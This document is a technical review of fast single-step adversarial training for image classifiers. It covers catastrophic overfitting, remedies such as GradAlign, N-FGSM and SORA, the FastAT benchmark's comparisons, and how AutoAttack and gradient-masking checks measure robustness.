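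The idea of random drift has another problem. Random movements should largely cancel when averaged, but Pan says this happens only with methods that add penalties. In plain FGSM training, Pan says, the drift has a consistent direction and eventually pulls the average with it. The measurements along the line come from plain FGSM runs, so something was probably pushing the weights in those runs. Whatever causes the drift, the measurements show that a stable training loss does not indicate stable robustness.

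In the public logs of Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging delayed collapse more reliably than it prevented it. In four of the eleven CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, the averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other seven, they did not collapse within the 100 epochs of training. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights collapsed later in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the timing.

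### Perturbations that reveal the label

Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed that FGSM perturbations can leak the correct label. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images so that the network later assigns any image with the trigger to a chosen class. In a related technique, every training image gets a pattern that indicates its true label. The network learns to rely on these patterns and fails on images without them.

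Zhao and colleagues think single-step training can produce a weak version of this effect by itself. If FGSM perturbations for ships share a pattern that those for frogs don't have, the network can use the pattern to recognise ships. It then does well on FGSM images but remains vulnerable to attacks whose perturbations lack the pattern.

To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and penalised the network when new perturbations were close to their class average. Fast training at ε = 16 on CIFAR-10 normally ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50. With the penalty, it did not collapse and ended with 21.00%. The penalty also prevented collapses on CIFAR-100 and with a second architecture.

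Another of their results fits the theory less well. In a healthy network, perturbations for different classes were easy to tell apart, but in a collapsed network their distributions overlapped completely. If perturbations reveal the label, the opposite should happen. Zhao and colleagues respond that the collapsed network developed a separate pathway for attacked images, and that the class patterns are only a small part of the perturbation. That is possible, but the penalty could also have worked by making the perturbations more varied.

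The comparison with backdoors did lead to some remedies. One is to fine-tune a collapsed network on unaltered images for one epoch and then resume fast training. In their results this kept all three runs stable, though Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. Another starts from the observation that collapsed networks contain weights far from the average for their layer. For each convolutional weight w, they add the penalty

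exp( |w − m| / m − 10 ) · |w − m|

where m is the average absolute weight in the layer. (The original formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The exponential factor is 1 when a weight is ten times m away from m, and under 0.01 when it is five times m away, so the penalty affects almost only extreme weights.

### Why large training epsilons are riskier

On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that all the methods they compared performed almost equally well up to ε = 6. Plain FGSM training failed above that, and fast training with a step of 1.25ε failed from ε = 10. Free training and PGD-2 training also collapsed, at somewhat larger values. More steps or a better starting point therefore increase the ε at which training collapses but don't prevent collapse altogether, as expected if the curvature term grows with the square of ε.

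Early stopping preserves some robustness, but the gap between fast training and PGD-10 training grows from 4.9 points at ε = 8 to 8.4 at ε = 16. At ε = 16, fast training with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy and PGD-10 training reached 30.65%, under an attack with 50 steps and ten restarts. Without early stopping, fast training would have ended near zero.

The safe range of ε also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, the methods began to differ above ε = 4. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at ε = 2 or 4. Wong and colleagues had tested fast training on ImageNet only at these two values, so their results there provide little evidence of how well a random start prevents collapse. At ε = 6, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM training did not, the reverse of the usual order. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to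 repeat the ImageNet runs with other seeds, so this result may be due to chance.

### Penalising misaligned gradients

GradAlign, the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose, adds their measure of local linearity to the training loss:

loss on the FGSM image + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and each evaluation draws a new random perturbation η. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction, regardless of their size. Minimising it keeps the loss close to linear, so the single step remains a good attack.

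In the GradAlign paper's experiments, the method prevented collapses on CIFAR-10 at every ε from 1 to 16, and also at 24 and 32. Its clean accuracy matched that of PGD-10 training, whereas early stopping often makes clean accuracy much lower. Training took about three times as long as plain FGSM, because GradAlign's penalty contains gradients and the weight update has to differentiate through a backward pass. FGSM training needs two passes per minibatch, so GradAlign takes roughly as long as six passes, not far below the eight that PGD-7 needs.

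Zhao and colleagues could not confirm this stability at ε = 16. The table gives their results at the end of CIFAR-10 training.

| Training at ε = 16 | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | 70.86% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Fast, with penalty on class patterns | 73.34% | 21.00% | 14.76% |
| Fast, with one epoch of clean fine-tuning | 73.79% | 21.75% | 15.11% |
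| Fast, with penalty on outlying weights | 74.84% | 22.70% | 15.70% |

GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs. Results conflict on whether it is reliable at this ε, perhaps because of differences in the training schedule or the value of λ. The successful remedies stay robust to the end of training, but their accuracy under PGD-50 is about the same as the 22.24% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion got from early stopping under a somewhat stronger attack. Their advantage over early stopping is mostly in clean accuracy, which was only 54.69% for the best checkpoint of ordinary fast training in the same experiments.

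### More noise and an adaptive step

N-FGSM takes almost the opposite approach to shortening the perturbation. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues proposed it in *Make Some Noise* (2022). As Teymourian and colleagues describe it, N-FGSM increases the random noise and drops the clipping step:

δ = η + α · sign( ∇L(x + η) ), with each value of η drawn uniformly from −kε to kε

This method adds noise of up to kε to each pixel value, with k greater than 1, and does not clip δ afterwards. Fast training uses k = 1 and then clips δ to the permitted range. If k = 2 and α = ε = 8, the noise can move a pixel value by up to 16 and the step adds or subtracts 8, so the network may train on changes of up to 24. Testing still uses a limit of 8. The method takes no more computation than fast training.

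If the noise and the sign of the gradient are independent, the root-mean-square change per pixel value in this example is about 12.2. Plain FGSM changes each value by 8 and collapses. A long perturbation is therefore not enough to cause a collapse, which counts against the lemma as a general explanation. N-FGSM can still work, probably because the gradient step is a smaller part of the total change and heavy noise forces the network to behave consistently over a wider region.

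SORA instead sets the step size by estimating where the loss stops rising. Let g be the image gradient before the step and g′ the gradient after it, and let p = sign(g). The slope of the loss in the direction p is p · g at the start, which equals the sum of the absolute gradient values, and p · g′ at the end. Write r for the ratio of the second slope to the first. If the loss is a quadratic function, the slope changes at a constant rate, so a slope that has fallen to r times its original value after a step of α₀ will reach zero at

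α* = α₀ / (1 − r)

Teymourian and colleagues set α₀ = 0.02 on the 0–1 scale, or about 5 pixel units, and limit the best step, α*, to 2ε. If the slope has fallen to zero, the best step is about 5 units. With r = 0.6, it is 0.05, or nearly 13 units. When r is about 0.68 or higher, the loss is close enough to linear that SORA uses the maximum of 16 units at ε = 8.

Each training iteration then goes as follows.

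1. Add noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value and compute the gradient g.
2. For each pixel value separately, draw a step size between 0 and α*, and move the value by that amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip the result to the valid range of pixel values, but not to ε.
4. Run the pass for the weight update, which also gives g′.
5. Include the new r in a running average, and use that average to set α* for the next minibatch.

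The step size comes from earlier minibatches and slightly older weights, which avoids an extra pass. This shortcut seems reasonable because a collapse affects the whole network. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for nearly the whole run, while on PathMNIST it kept changing the step.

The table compares the methods at ε = 8 with a PreAct ResNet-18. AAER is the penalty on abnormal examples from the work that Lin describes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

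| Training | PathMNIST clean | PathMNIST AutoAttack | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

On PathMNIST, SORA is the only one of these methods that makes the network meaningfully robust. N-FGSM and AAER classify clean images well enough but fail almost completely under attack. On ImageNet-100, SORA leads AAER by 1.4 points under AutoAttack, a much smaller gap than on PathMNIST, and by nine points on clean images.

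Teymourian and colleagues ran each rival with the best settings from earlier work and SORA with one fixed set of its own. This comparison tests whether a method works on new data without tuning, which matters for a procedure meant to save time, but it doesn't show that N-FGSM can't work on PathMNIST. They searched for better settings and report finding either none that worked well on PathMNIST or some that did but performed much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Someone who only needs a PathMNIST classifier could accept settings that perform worse on other datasets.

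### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. After each epoch, a PGD-10 attack on 1,000 held-out images measures the robustness of the current weights. The reset rule is

if (best accuracy so far − current accuracy) > 8 points, set w to w̄

with at least three epochs between resets and at most five resets per run. In 600 epochs of healthy training, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every observed collapse was at least 9.6 points below. A threshold of 8 lies between the two.

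The reset rule runs on top of a new training method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The penalty requires a third forward pass, and a full CIFAR-10 run takes 1.05 hours. The strongest two-pass fast methods take 0.7 to 0.8 hours, and multi-step training takes about two hours. Two of the four CIFAR-10 runs without resets collapsed, compared with none of the four that used the reset rule. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

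Four runs are very few for a method whose main claimed advantage is reliability. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%, which is no better than the rate observed without resets. The rule was also active in only one of the four runs. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes, it never triggered a reset in the main runs, so those results come from the underlying method.

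A comparison within a single seed is more convincing. Two runs, with thresholds of 8 and 10 points, were identical up to epoch 18. With the threshold of 8, the rule triggered at the first abnormal epoch, and the network ended with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the threshold of 10, it triggered one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network ended with 7.94%. A reset at a fixed epoch, without detection, also rescued this seed and gave 49.99%, so a reset can save a run, but only if it comes early enough.

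The rule can also miss a collapse. One of the two collapsed runs without resets still had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the held-out images, but only 25.6% under PGD-50 on the test images and 7.57% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the held-out distribution, which is puzzling because training is not supposed to use those images. When Pan ran the same seed with the reset rule, it reached 50.40% without any resets, so the rule cannot have prevented a collapse. Pan notes that small changes to the code can alter which seeds collapse, so this run may have avoided it by chance.

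Resetting to the averaged weights also works only if those weights are robust. In plain FGSM training they become less robust too, and with no limit on resets, the rule triggered 68 in 100 epochs. With a limit, the model reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's averaged weights without any resets.

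## Free, fast and multi-step training under equal conditions

The original results for free and fast training come from very different experiments. Shafahi and colleagues trained a wide residual network and attacked it with PGD-20, while Wong and colleagues trained a much smaller one on a shorter schedule and attacked it with PGD-50. We can therefore learn little about the training procedures by comparing the two accuracies under attack.

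Small differences in settings can matter more than the choice of method. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a slightly different weight decay, the penalty on large weights, can reduce robust accuracy by more than 7%. As the number of fast methods grew, *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) still reported inconsistent training settings and training costs. Wong and colleagues reran free training and PGD-7 on their own network, but only with short schedules and before most of the newer methods existed.

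### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao rewrote over twenty methods in a single codebase and trained them all the same way. Each run lasts 100 epochs, with minibatches of 128 images, a learning rate that rises and falls once, and label smoothing of 0.4. The network is a ResNet-18 for the CIFAR sets and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Epsilon is 8/255 in both training and testing. They forbid extra training images because leading entries in public rankings use up to hundreds of millions of generated ones.

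Each method trains three times with different random seeds. After every epoch, PGD-10 attacks 1,000 held-out training images (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet), and the checkpoint with the highest accuracy becomes the final model. The benchmark records accuracy under several attacks, GPU time and peak memory. On CIFAR-10, the main results were:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, mean ± standard deviation | Seconds |
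|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 |
| Fast | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 2,937 |

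The last five rows are newer single-step methods. FGSM-RS-CS is a version of fast training designed to converge more smoothly. FGSM-PGI, from Jia and colleagues, reuses earlier perturbations. LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025), targets the label information in single-step perturbations. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

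Small differences in training time mean little here. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images at the same size, so a method should take about the same time on both. Yet fast training took 1,902 seconds on one and 2,066 on the other, and LIET took 2,605 and 2,344. Free and fast training therefore take about the same time.

### Which PGD result is the fair reference

Free training and PGD training have almost identical accuracy under AutoAttack, 44.34% and 44.33%, and free training takes less than a third of the time. But PGD training with weight averaging, in the next row, reaches 50.49%. Whether free training matches PGD training depends on whether the free-trained networks also used weight averaging.

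The benchmark paper is inconsistent about weight averaging. It states that every method uses it, with a decay rate of 0.9995, so that no method gains an advantage. But if every method did, there would be no reason for two PGD rows.

The memory figures suggest that only the plain PGD row lacks averaging. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD peaks at 1.30 GB, while free training, fast training and PGD with averaging peak at 1.39 or 1.40 GB. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain PGD uses 4.47 GB and the other three use 4.56 or 4.57 GB. The difference stays at about 0.09 GB although the images are larger, as expected if it comes from storing extra copies of the weights. Pan later described the benchmark's plain FGSM result as rescued by averaging, which implies that the unlabelled single-step rows used averaging too.

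PGD with averaging is very probably the fair reference for free and fast training. Compared with it, free training's accuracy is 6.2 points lower under AutoAttack and 7.2 points lower on clean images. Fast training's is 7.4 points lower under AutoAttack and 4.7 points lower on clean images.

The benchmark's main claim, that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD with much less compute, also depends on the choice of reference. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 other methods have a higher AutoAttack accuracy than plain PGD, though free training's lead is only 0.01 points. None of the 19 beats PGD with averaging under that attack, but the best come within half a point of it with about 40% of the training time.

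### How much weight averaging contributes

Averaging adds 6.2 points to PGD's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. It lowers clean accuracy by 3.0, 1.5 and 3.3 points, and it takes almost no extra time. On CIFAR-10, the gain in AutoAttack accuracy is larger than the whole range from N-FGSM to NuAT.

Some of the gain from averaging probably makes up for a poor baseline. Wong and colleagues trained PGD-7 for 40 epochs and got 50.69% under PGD-50 with ten restarts, while the benchmark's plain PGD networks trained for 100 epochs and got only 46.31% under PGD-50. Robust overfitting is the likely cause. Keeping the best checkpoint may not fully fix this, because Rice and colleagues found that smooth learning-rate schedules also lower peak robust accuracy. Averaging raises the benchmark's PGD-50 accuracy to 54.17%, so the improvement over a well-scheduled PGD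 run may be closer to three or four points than to eight.

Free training may gain less from averaging, because Cheng and colleagues found that free-trained networks overfitted less. That could explain why free training matched PGD in 2019 but falls behind now that PGD training has improved. This is a guess, because the benchmark has no free-trained networks without averaging.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

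| Training | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 48.98% | 21.76% | 36.06% | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| Fast | 49.00% | 21.42% | 43.91% | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| PGD | 59.11% | 21.44% | 51.37% | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.62% | 26.90% | 48.07% | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% | 24.86% | 47.50% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
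| FGSM-RS-CS | 54.79% | 26.20% | 43.63% | 18.74% | 10,000 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 26.29% | 47.89% | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 44.80% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| NuAT | 52.63% | 14.41% | 26.63% | 10.20% | 15,309 |

Free training does worst on Tiny-ImageNet, where it gets about two-thirds as many images right under attack as PGD with averaging, and its accuracy on clean images is twelve points lower. It is also well behind fast training on both measures. Replaying minibatches may reduce accuracy more with 200 classes than with ten.

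N-FGSM is more accurate than both fast and free training on all three datasets, on clean images and under AutoAttack, and takes about the same time. Under these conditions, there seems to be little reason to use either older method except as a baseline.

The only single-step method in the benchmark with a higher mean accuracy under AutoAttack than PGD with averaging is LIET, which reaches 19.88% on Tiny-ImageNet. It leads by a tenth of a point, less than the variation between seeds, and its clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet and seven points lower on CIFAR-100. FGSM-PGI is slightly less robust than LIET on both datasets, but its clean accuracy is within about a point of PGD with averaging. It takes under 40% of PGD's time, though on Tiny-ImageNet it needs 18.57 GB of memory, four times as much as PGD.

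Pan and Yao find that the ranking of methods is broadly the same across datasets, with the large exception of NuAT, which is the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but among the worst on the other two. Pan attributes the failure to NuAT's main penalty, which uses the nuclear norm, a measure of size for a whole matrix of outputs. Pan's own method contains the same term. The method does well on CIFAR-10 when the term has a weight of 4.0, but the same weight gave 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet, and reducing it to about 1 fixed both results. NuAT's poor results may therefore come more from a setting chosen for CIFAR-10 than from the penalty itself.

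GradAlign's cost also grows badly. On Tiny-ImageNet it took 35,944 seconds, a quarter longer than PGD, and reached 17.87% under AutoAttack.

### What the spread across seeds means for a single run

The three fast training runs on CIFAR-10 varied widely, with a mean of 43.09% and a standard deviation of 5.33 points. The worst run must have scored between 36.9% and 40.0%, and the best between 46.2% and 49.2%. Two runs near 46% and one near 37% would fit, and 37% is about what plain FGSM training reached in the benchmark. That pattern would suggest that one run collapsed and that averaging or checkpoint selection saved part of its robustness.

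A single run of fast training may produce a network nine or ten points less robust than another seed would have given. The three free-trained networks were within about a third of a point of each other. Free training's average lead of 1.3 points is too small to establish which method is better on average, but its results are clearly more predictable.

Running fast training three times and keeping the best network would take about 5,700 seconds, which is most of the time needed for one PGD run. Even the best of the benchmark's three runs was at least a point below PGD with averaging.

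ELLE, a single-step method that encourages a locally linear loss, is a more extreme case. Its mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Unless one run scored higher than every other method in the table, the worst run must have scored between 3% and 4%. The standard deviation under PGD-10, the attack used to select checkpoints, was only 3.46 points, so the failure was hard to detect during selection.

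### High clean accuracy with little robustness

SSAT, a single-step method from 2021, has the highest clean accuracy in the benchmark on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, at 66.79% and 59.82%. Under AutoAttack it gets only 18.83% and 11.94%. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy is 84.80% and its AutoAttack accuracy is 38.33%, twelve points below that of PGD with averaging.

Testing only with PGD-50 would have made SSAT look more robust than plain PGD training. On CIFAR-10, SSAT networks have 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50, five points more than plain PGD networks, with almost the same clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, the accuracy of the SSAT networks is 13 points lower than under PGD-50, while that of the plain PGD networks is two points lower.

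Pan and Yao group SSAT with GAT and FGSM-PCO as methods with high clean accuracy but some of the lowest robustness. That is true on Tiny-ImageNet, where GAT and FGSM-PCO both have clean accuracy above 57% but only about 11% under AutoAttack. The description is misleading for these two methods on CIFAR-10. There GAT reaches 85.10% on clean images and 49.15% under AutoAttack, which is 2.7 points higher and 1.3 points lower, respectively, than PGD with averaging. Many users would accept that trade, especially as GAT takes 2,876 seconds instead of 7,027.

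### A second protocol

The results differ under another set of equal conditions. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with several of these methods. They trained for 110 epochs, keeping the learning rate constant until epoch 100 and then cutting it twice.

| Training | Clean, Pan and Yao | AutoAttack, Pan and Yao | Clean, Zhao and colleagues | AutoAttack, Zhao and colleagues |
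|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 77.66% | 43.09% | 83.69% | 42.80% |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 81.38% | 44.37% |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 80.35% | 44.54% |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 80.45% | 43.92% |
| GAT | 85.10% | 49.15% | 81.53% | 47.68% |

In both studies, free training scores one to two points higher than fast training under AutoAttack and about two points lower on clean images. The studies differ more on N-FGSM and GradAlign. Under attack, N-FGSM leads free training by 3.4 points in one study but only 0.2 in the other, and GradAlign goes from leading free training to trailing it slightly.

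Averaging and label smoothing may account for much of this. A technique can help one method by four points and another by none, so these two could favour some methods even though every method uses them, contrary to what Pan and Yao argue. Equal settings remove one kind of unfairness, but the ranking still depends on which settings the methods share. N-FGSM's clear advantage over free training may therefore hold only under the benchmark's recipe.

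### Newer results under the benchmark's protocol

Pan followed the benchmark's protocol to test the method that resets collapsing networks to their averaged weights, and compared it with the published results. The method's AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, the highest of any fast method in the comparison on all three. It matched PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 and beat it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On the CIFAR sets, it took roughly half as long to train as PGD with averaging.

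The CIFAR-100 lead depends on tuning. Pan's method has two penalties with adjustable weights. With the weights that worked best on Tiny-ImageNet, it averaged 26.10% on CIFAR-100, below both LIET and PGD with averaging. The final setting scored a point higher. Pan reports the search in AutoAttack accuracy, apparently on the test images, and compares the best setting with older methods that were not retuned. Choosing and comparing settings this way could easily produce a lead of a quarter of a point.

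Pan also checked whether different methods resist attacks on the same images. Across 16 networks that had not collapsed, the average rank correlation was 0.82, so largely the same images are hard for the different methods. Ranking the images by their difficulty without an attack gave a correlation almost as high, at 0.79.

### Costs and conditions outside the tables

The benchmark uses one training epsilon throughout. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) note in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that fast training's random start works less well at larger limits. The ranking could be quite different at 4/255 or 16/255. The networks are also small, while the original case for free training was based on a much wider network.

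Pan and Yao helped develop four of the six best single-step methods on CIFAR-10: LIET and three methods that start from perturbations shared across images. Public code makes errors easier to find, but replication by another group would be more useful than reporting the results to another decimal place.

The recorded times cover one training run with settings already chosen. Teymourian and colleagues point out that several fast methods need extensive tuning for each dataset and network, which defeats the purpose of fast training. Pan's CIFAR-100 results include 28 runs at settings other than the final one, which took about 29 hours in total at 1.05 hours each. Some of these were control experiments and repeated seeds rather than tuning, but about fifteen PGD runs would have fit in the same time.

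## What accuracy under attack does and does not show

The benchmark rankings are based on accuracy under attack, so they depend on how well the attack searches for perturbations that cause misclassification. When an attack fails on an image, such a perturbation may still exist.

### Why attacked accuracy is an upper bound

For a given network and test epsilon, let R be the set of test images that the network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, and let S be the set it still classifies correctly after an attack.

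1. The attack uses only permitted perturbations, so every image in R survives it and belongs to S.
2. S therefore has at least as many images as R, and attacked accuracy is at least as high as true robust accuracy.

The reverse doesn't hold. An image that survives one run of PGD-50 has withstood only about fifty of the permitted perturbations.

Upper bounds can also rank two networks wrongly. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 results, LIET scored 1.8 points higher than PGD training with weight averaging under PGD-50, but half a point lower under AutoAttack.

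### Combining attacks image by image

Different attacks often break different images. An attacker who knows the network can use whichever attack works on each image, so an image should count as correct only if it survives all of them. In this made-up example, two attacks each try ten images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
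| Unaltered | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Attack A | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 50% |
| Both | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 30% |

Reporting the lower of the two accuracies would give 50%, although the attacker can break all but three images. Another reason Carlini and colleagues recommend the combined figure is that it prevents claims that one network is more robust against attack X and another against attack Y. Such claims are useless if one of the attacks is weak.

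### Steps, step size, restarts and loss

Running PGD for more steps helps only if the attack is still making progress. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at 8/255, attacks with a step size of 1 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one defence took a million. But when Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, the loss usually levelled off early, at a lower value than a better search could reach.

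A large step covers the permitted range quickly but jumps over narrow peaks, while a small one can get stuck near its starting point. Croce and Hein found that the best step size varied between networks, so an attack with one fixed step size is poorly suited to some of them. Restarts protect against an unlucky starting point, and their results combine like those of different attacks.

The choice of loss can matter more than any of these. Suppose a network's three highest scores for an image are 5 for the true class and 3 and 1 for two wrong ones. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.14, and its gradient gives the attack a direction. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the network's decisions unchanged but lowers the probability of the highest-scoring wrong class to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit number format rounds this to zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD doesn't move from its starting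 point.

Croce and Hein avoid this with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, where logits are the network's raw scores:

DLR = −(true class's score − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example it is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves it unchanged. It becomes positive once the network misclassifies the image.

Across 43 networks, PGD with 100 steps and five restarts reduced average accuracy to 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss, using the step size that worked best most often. Automatically adapting the step size lowered these averages by only 0.8 and 1.9 points.

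### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and combines the results image by image.

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps and chooses its own step size. At ε = 8 it starts with steps of 16, then checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and more often after that. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. This catches networks that looked robust because someone tested them with a badly chosen step size.
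2. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss makes nine runs, each towards a different wrong class. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class. It catches networks whose cross-entropy gradient has vanished, and images where only one particular wrong class is within reach.
3. FAB, also aimed at nine wrong classes, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. It uses gradients of the scores instead of climbing a loss, so it can succeed where the loss surface misleads Auto-PGD.
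4. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 tries. It catches networks whose gradients are useless, because it doesn't use gradients at all.

The table shows how these attacks performed on four CIFAR-10 networks at ε ≈ 8, next to the accuracy each defence's paper reported.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
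|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast training | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Bilateral training | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Level-set training | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For the fast-trained network, the other three attacks together broke only one image in 10,000 that the DLR attack had missed. On the other networks, at least one attack failed badly. FAB broke no images on k-winners-take-all, a defence that makes the network's output jump abruptly as the image changes. The DLR attack was the most dependable across all 49 networks in the study's main tests. Accuracy under DLR was never more than 12 points above accuracy under the best attack, while for each of the other attacks the gap was at least 59 points on some network.

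Wang and Zhang proposed bilateral training, but the random-start FGSM network they used as a comparison, which had 42.9% accuracy under PGD-20, was probably more robust.

AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than each network's original paper reported for 48 of the 49 networks, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original test had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. The accuracy of the public PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

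Under a better attack, the public free-trained network's accuracy fell from 46.19% to 41.47%, which moved it from slightly ahead of the fast-trained network to 1.7 points behind. But free training had the higher average in both sets of tests run under equal conditions. A better attack measures robustness more accurately, but it can't correct for differences in architecture and schedule between networks.

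Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. When they ran Square Attack with 10,000 tries and ten restarts against the k-winners-take-all defense, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Gradient masking hides harmful perturbations from attacks that follow gradients. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) lists three ways to cause it: removing useful gradients, making them too small, or adding noise. Researchers can mask gradients by accident. The scaled-up scores, for example, make gradients too small. If a network adds noise at test time, the attacker can average it out. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step and found that one randomised network had an accuracy of 26.3%, compared with the reported 52.8%.

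Carlini and colleagues describe several checks, which detect different failures.

Doubling the number of attack steps should not lower accuracy much. If it does, the search stopped too early. This check can't detect a gradient of zero, because an attack that doesn't move gives the same result after 50 steps as after 5,000. It also misses less extreme cases. SSAT, the benchmark method with high clean accuracy, lost only 0.24 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 between PGD-20 and PGD-50 but another 13 points under AutoAttack.

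An attack with no limit on the perturbation should bring accuracy to zero, since it could replace the image with a picture of another class. If accuracy stays above zero, the attack is missing perturbations that exist, because of either a programming error or misleading gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a multi-step attack with cross-entropy loss left a small ballot-reading network with 16% accuracy at ε = 255/255, where every pixel can take any value.

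Attacks that don't use gradients have less information than attacks that do, so they should do worse. If they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this for individual images as well as on average. Perturbations computed on a similar, undefended network provide another test, since they don't use the defended network's gradients. Randomness in a network can make gradient-free attacks fail too, so a poor result from such an attack doesn't rule out gradient masking.

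On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of nine networks and tied for strongest on the ninth. Wong and colleagues had reported 88.77% accuracy for a fast-trained network, but its accuracy was 86.34% under the DLR attack, 83.07% under Square Attack and 82.93% under all four attacks together. Exact verification had covered perturbations only up to 0.1, and at 0.3 PGD had apparently missed many harmful perturbations.

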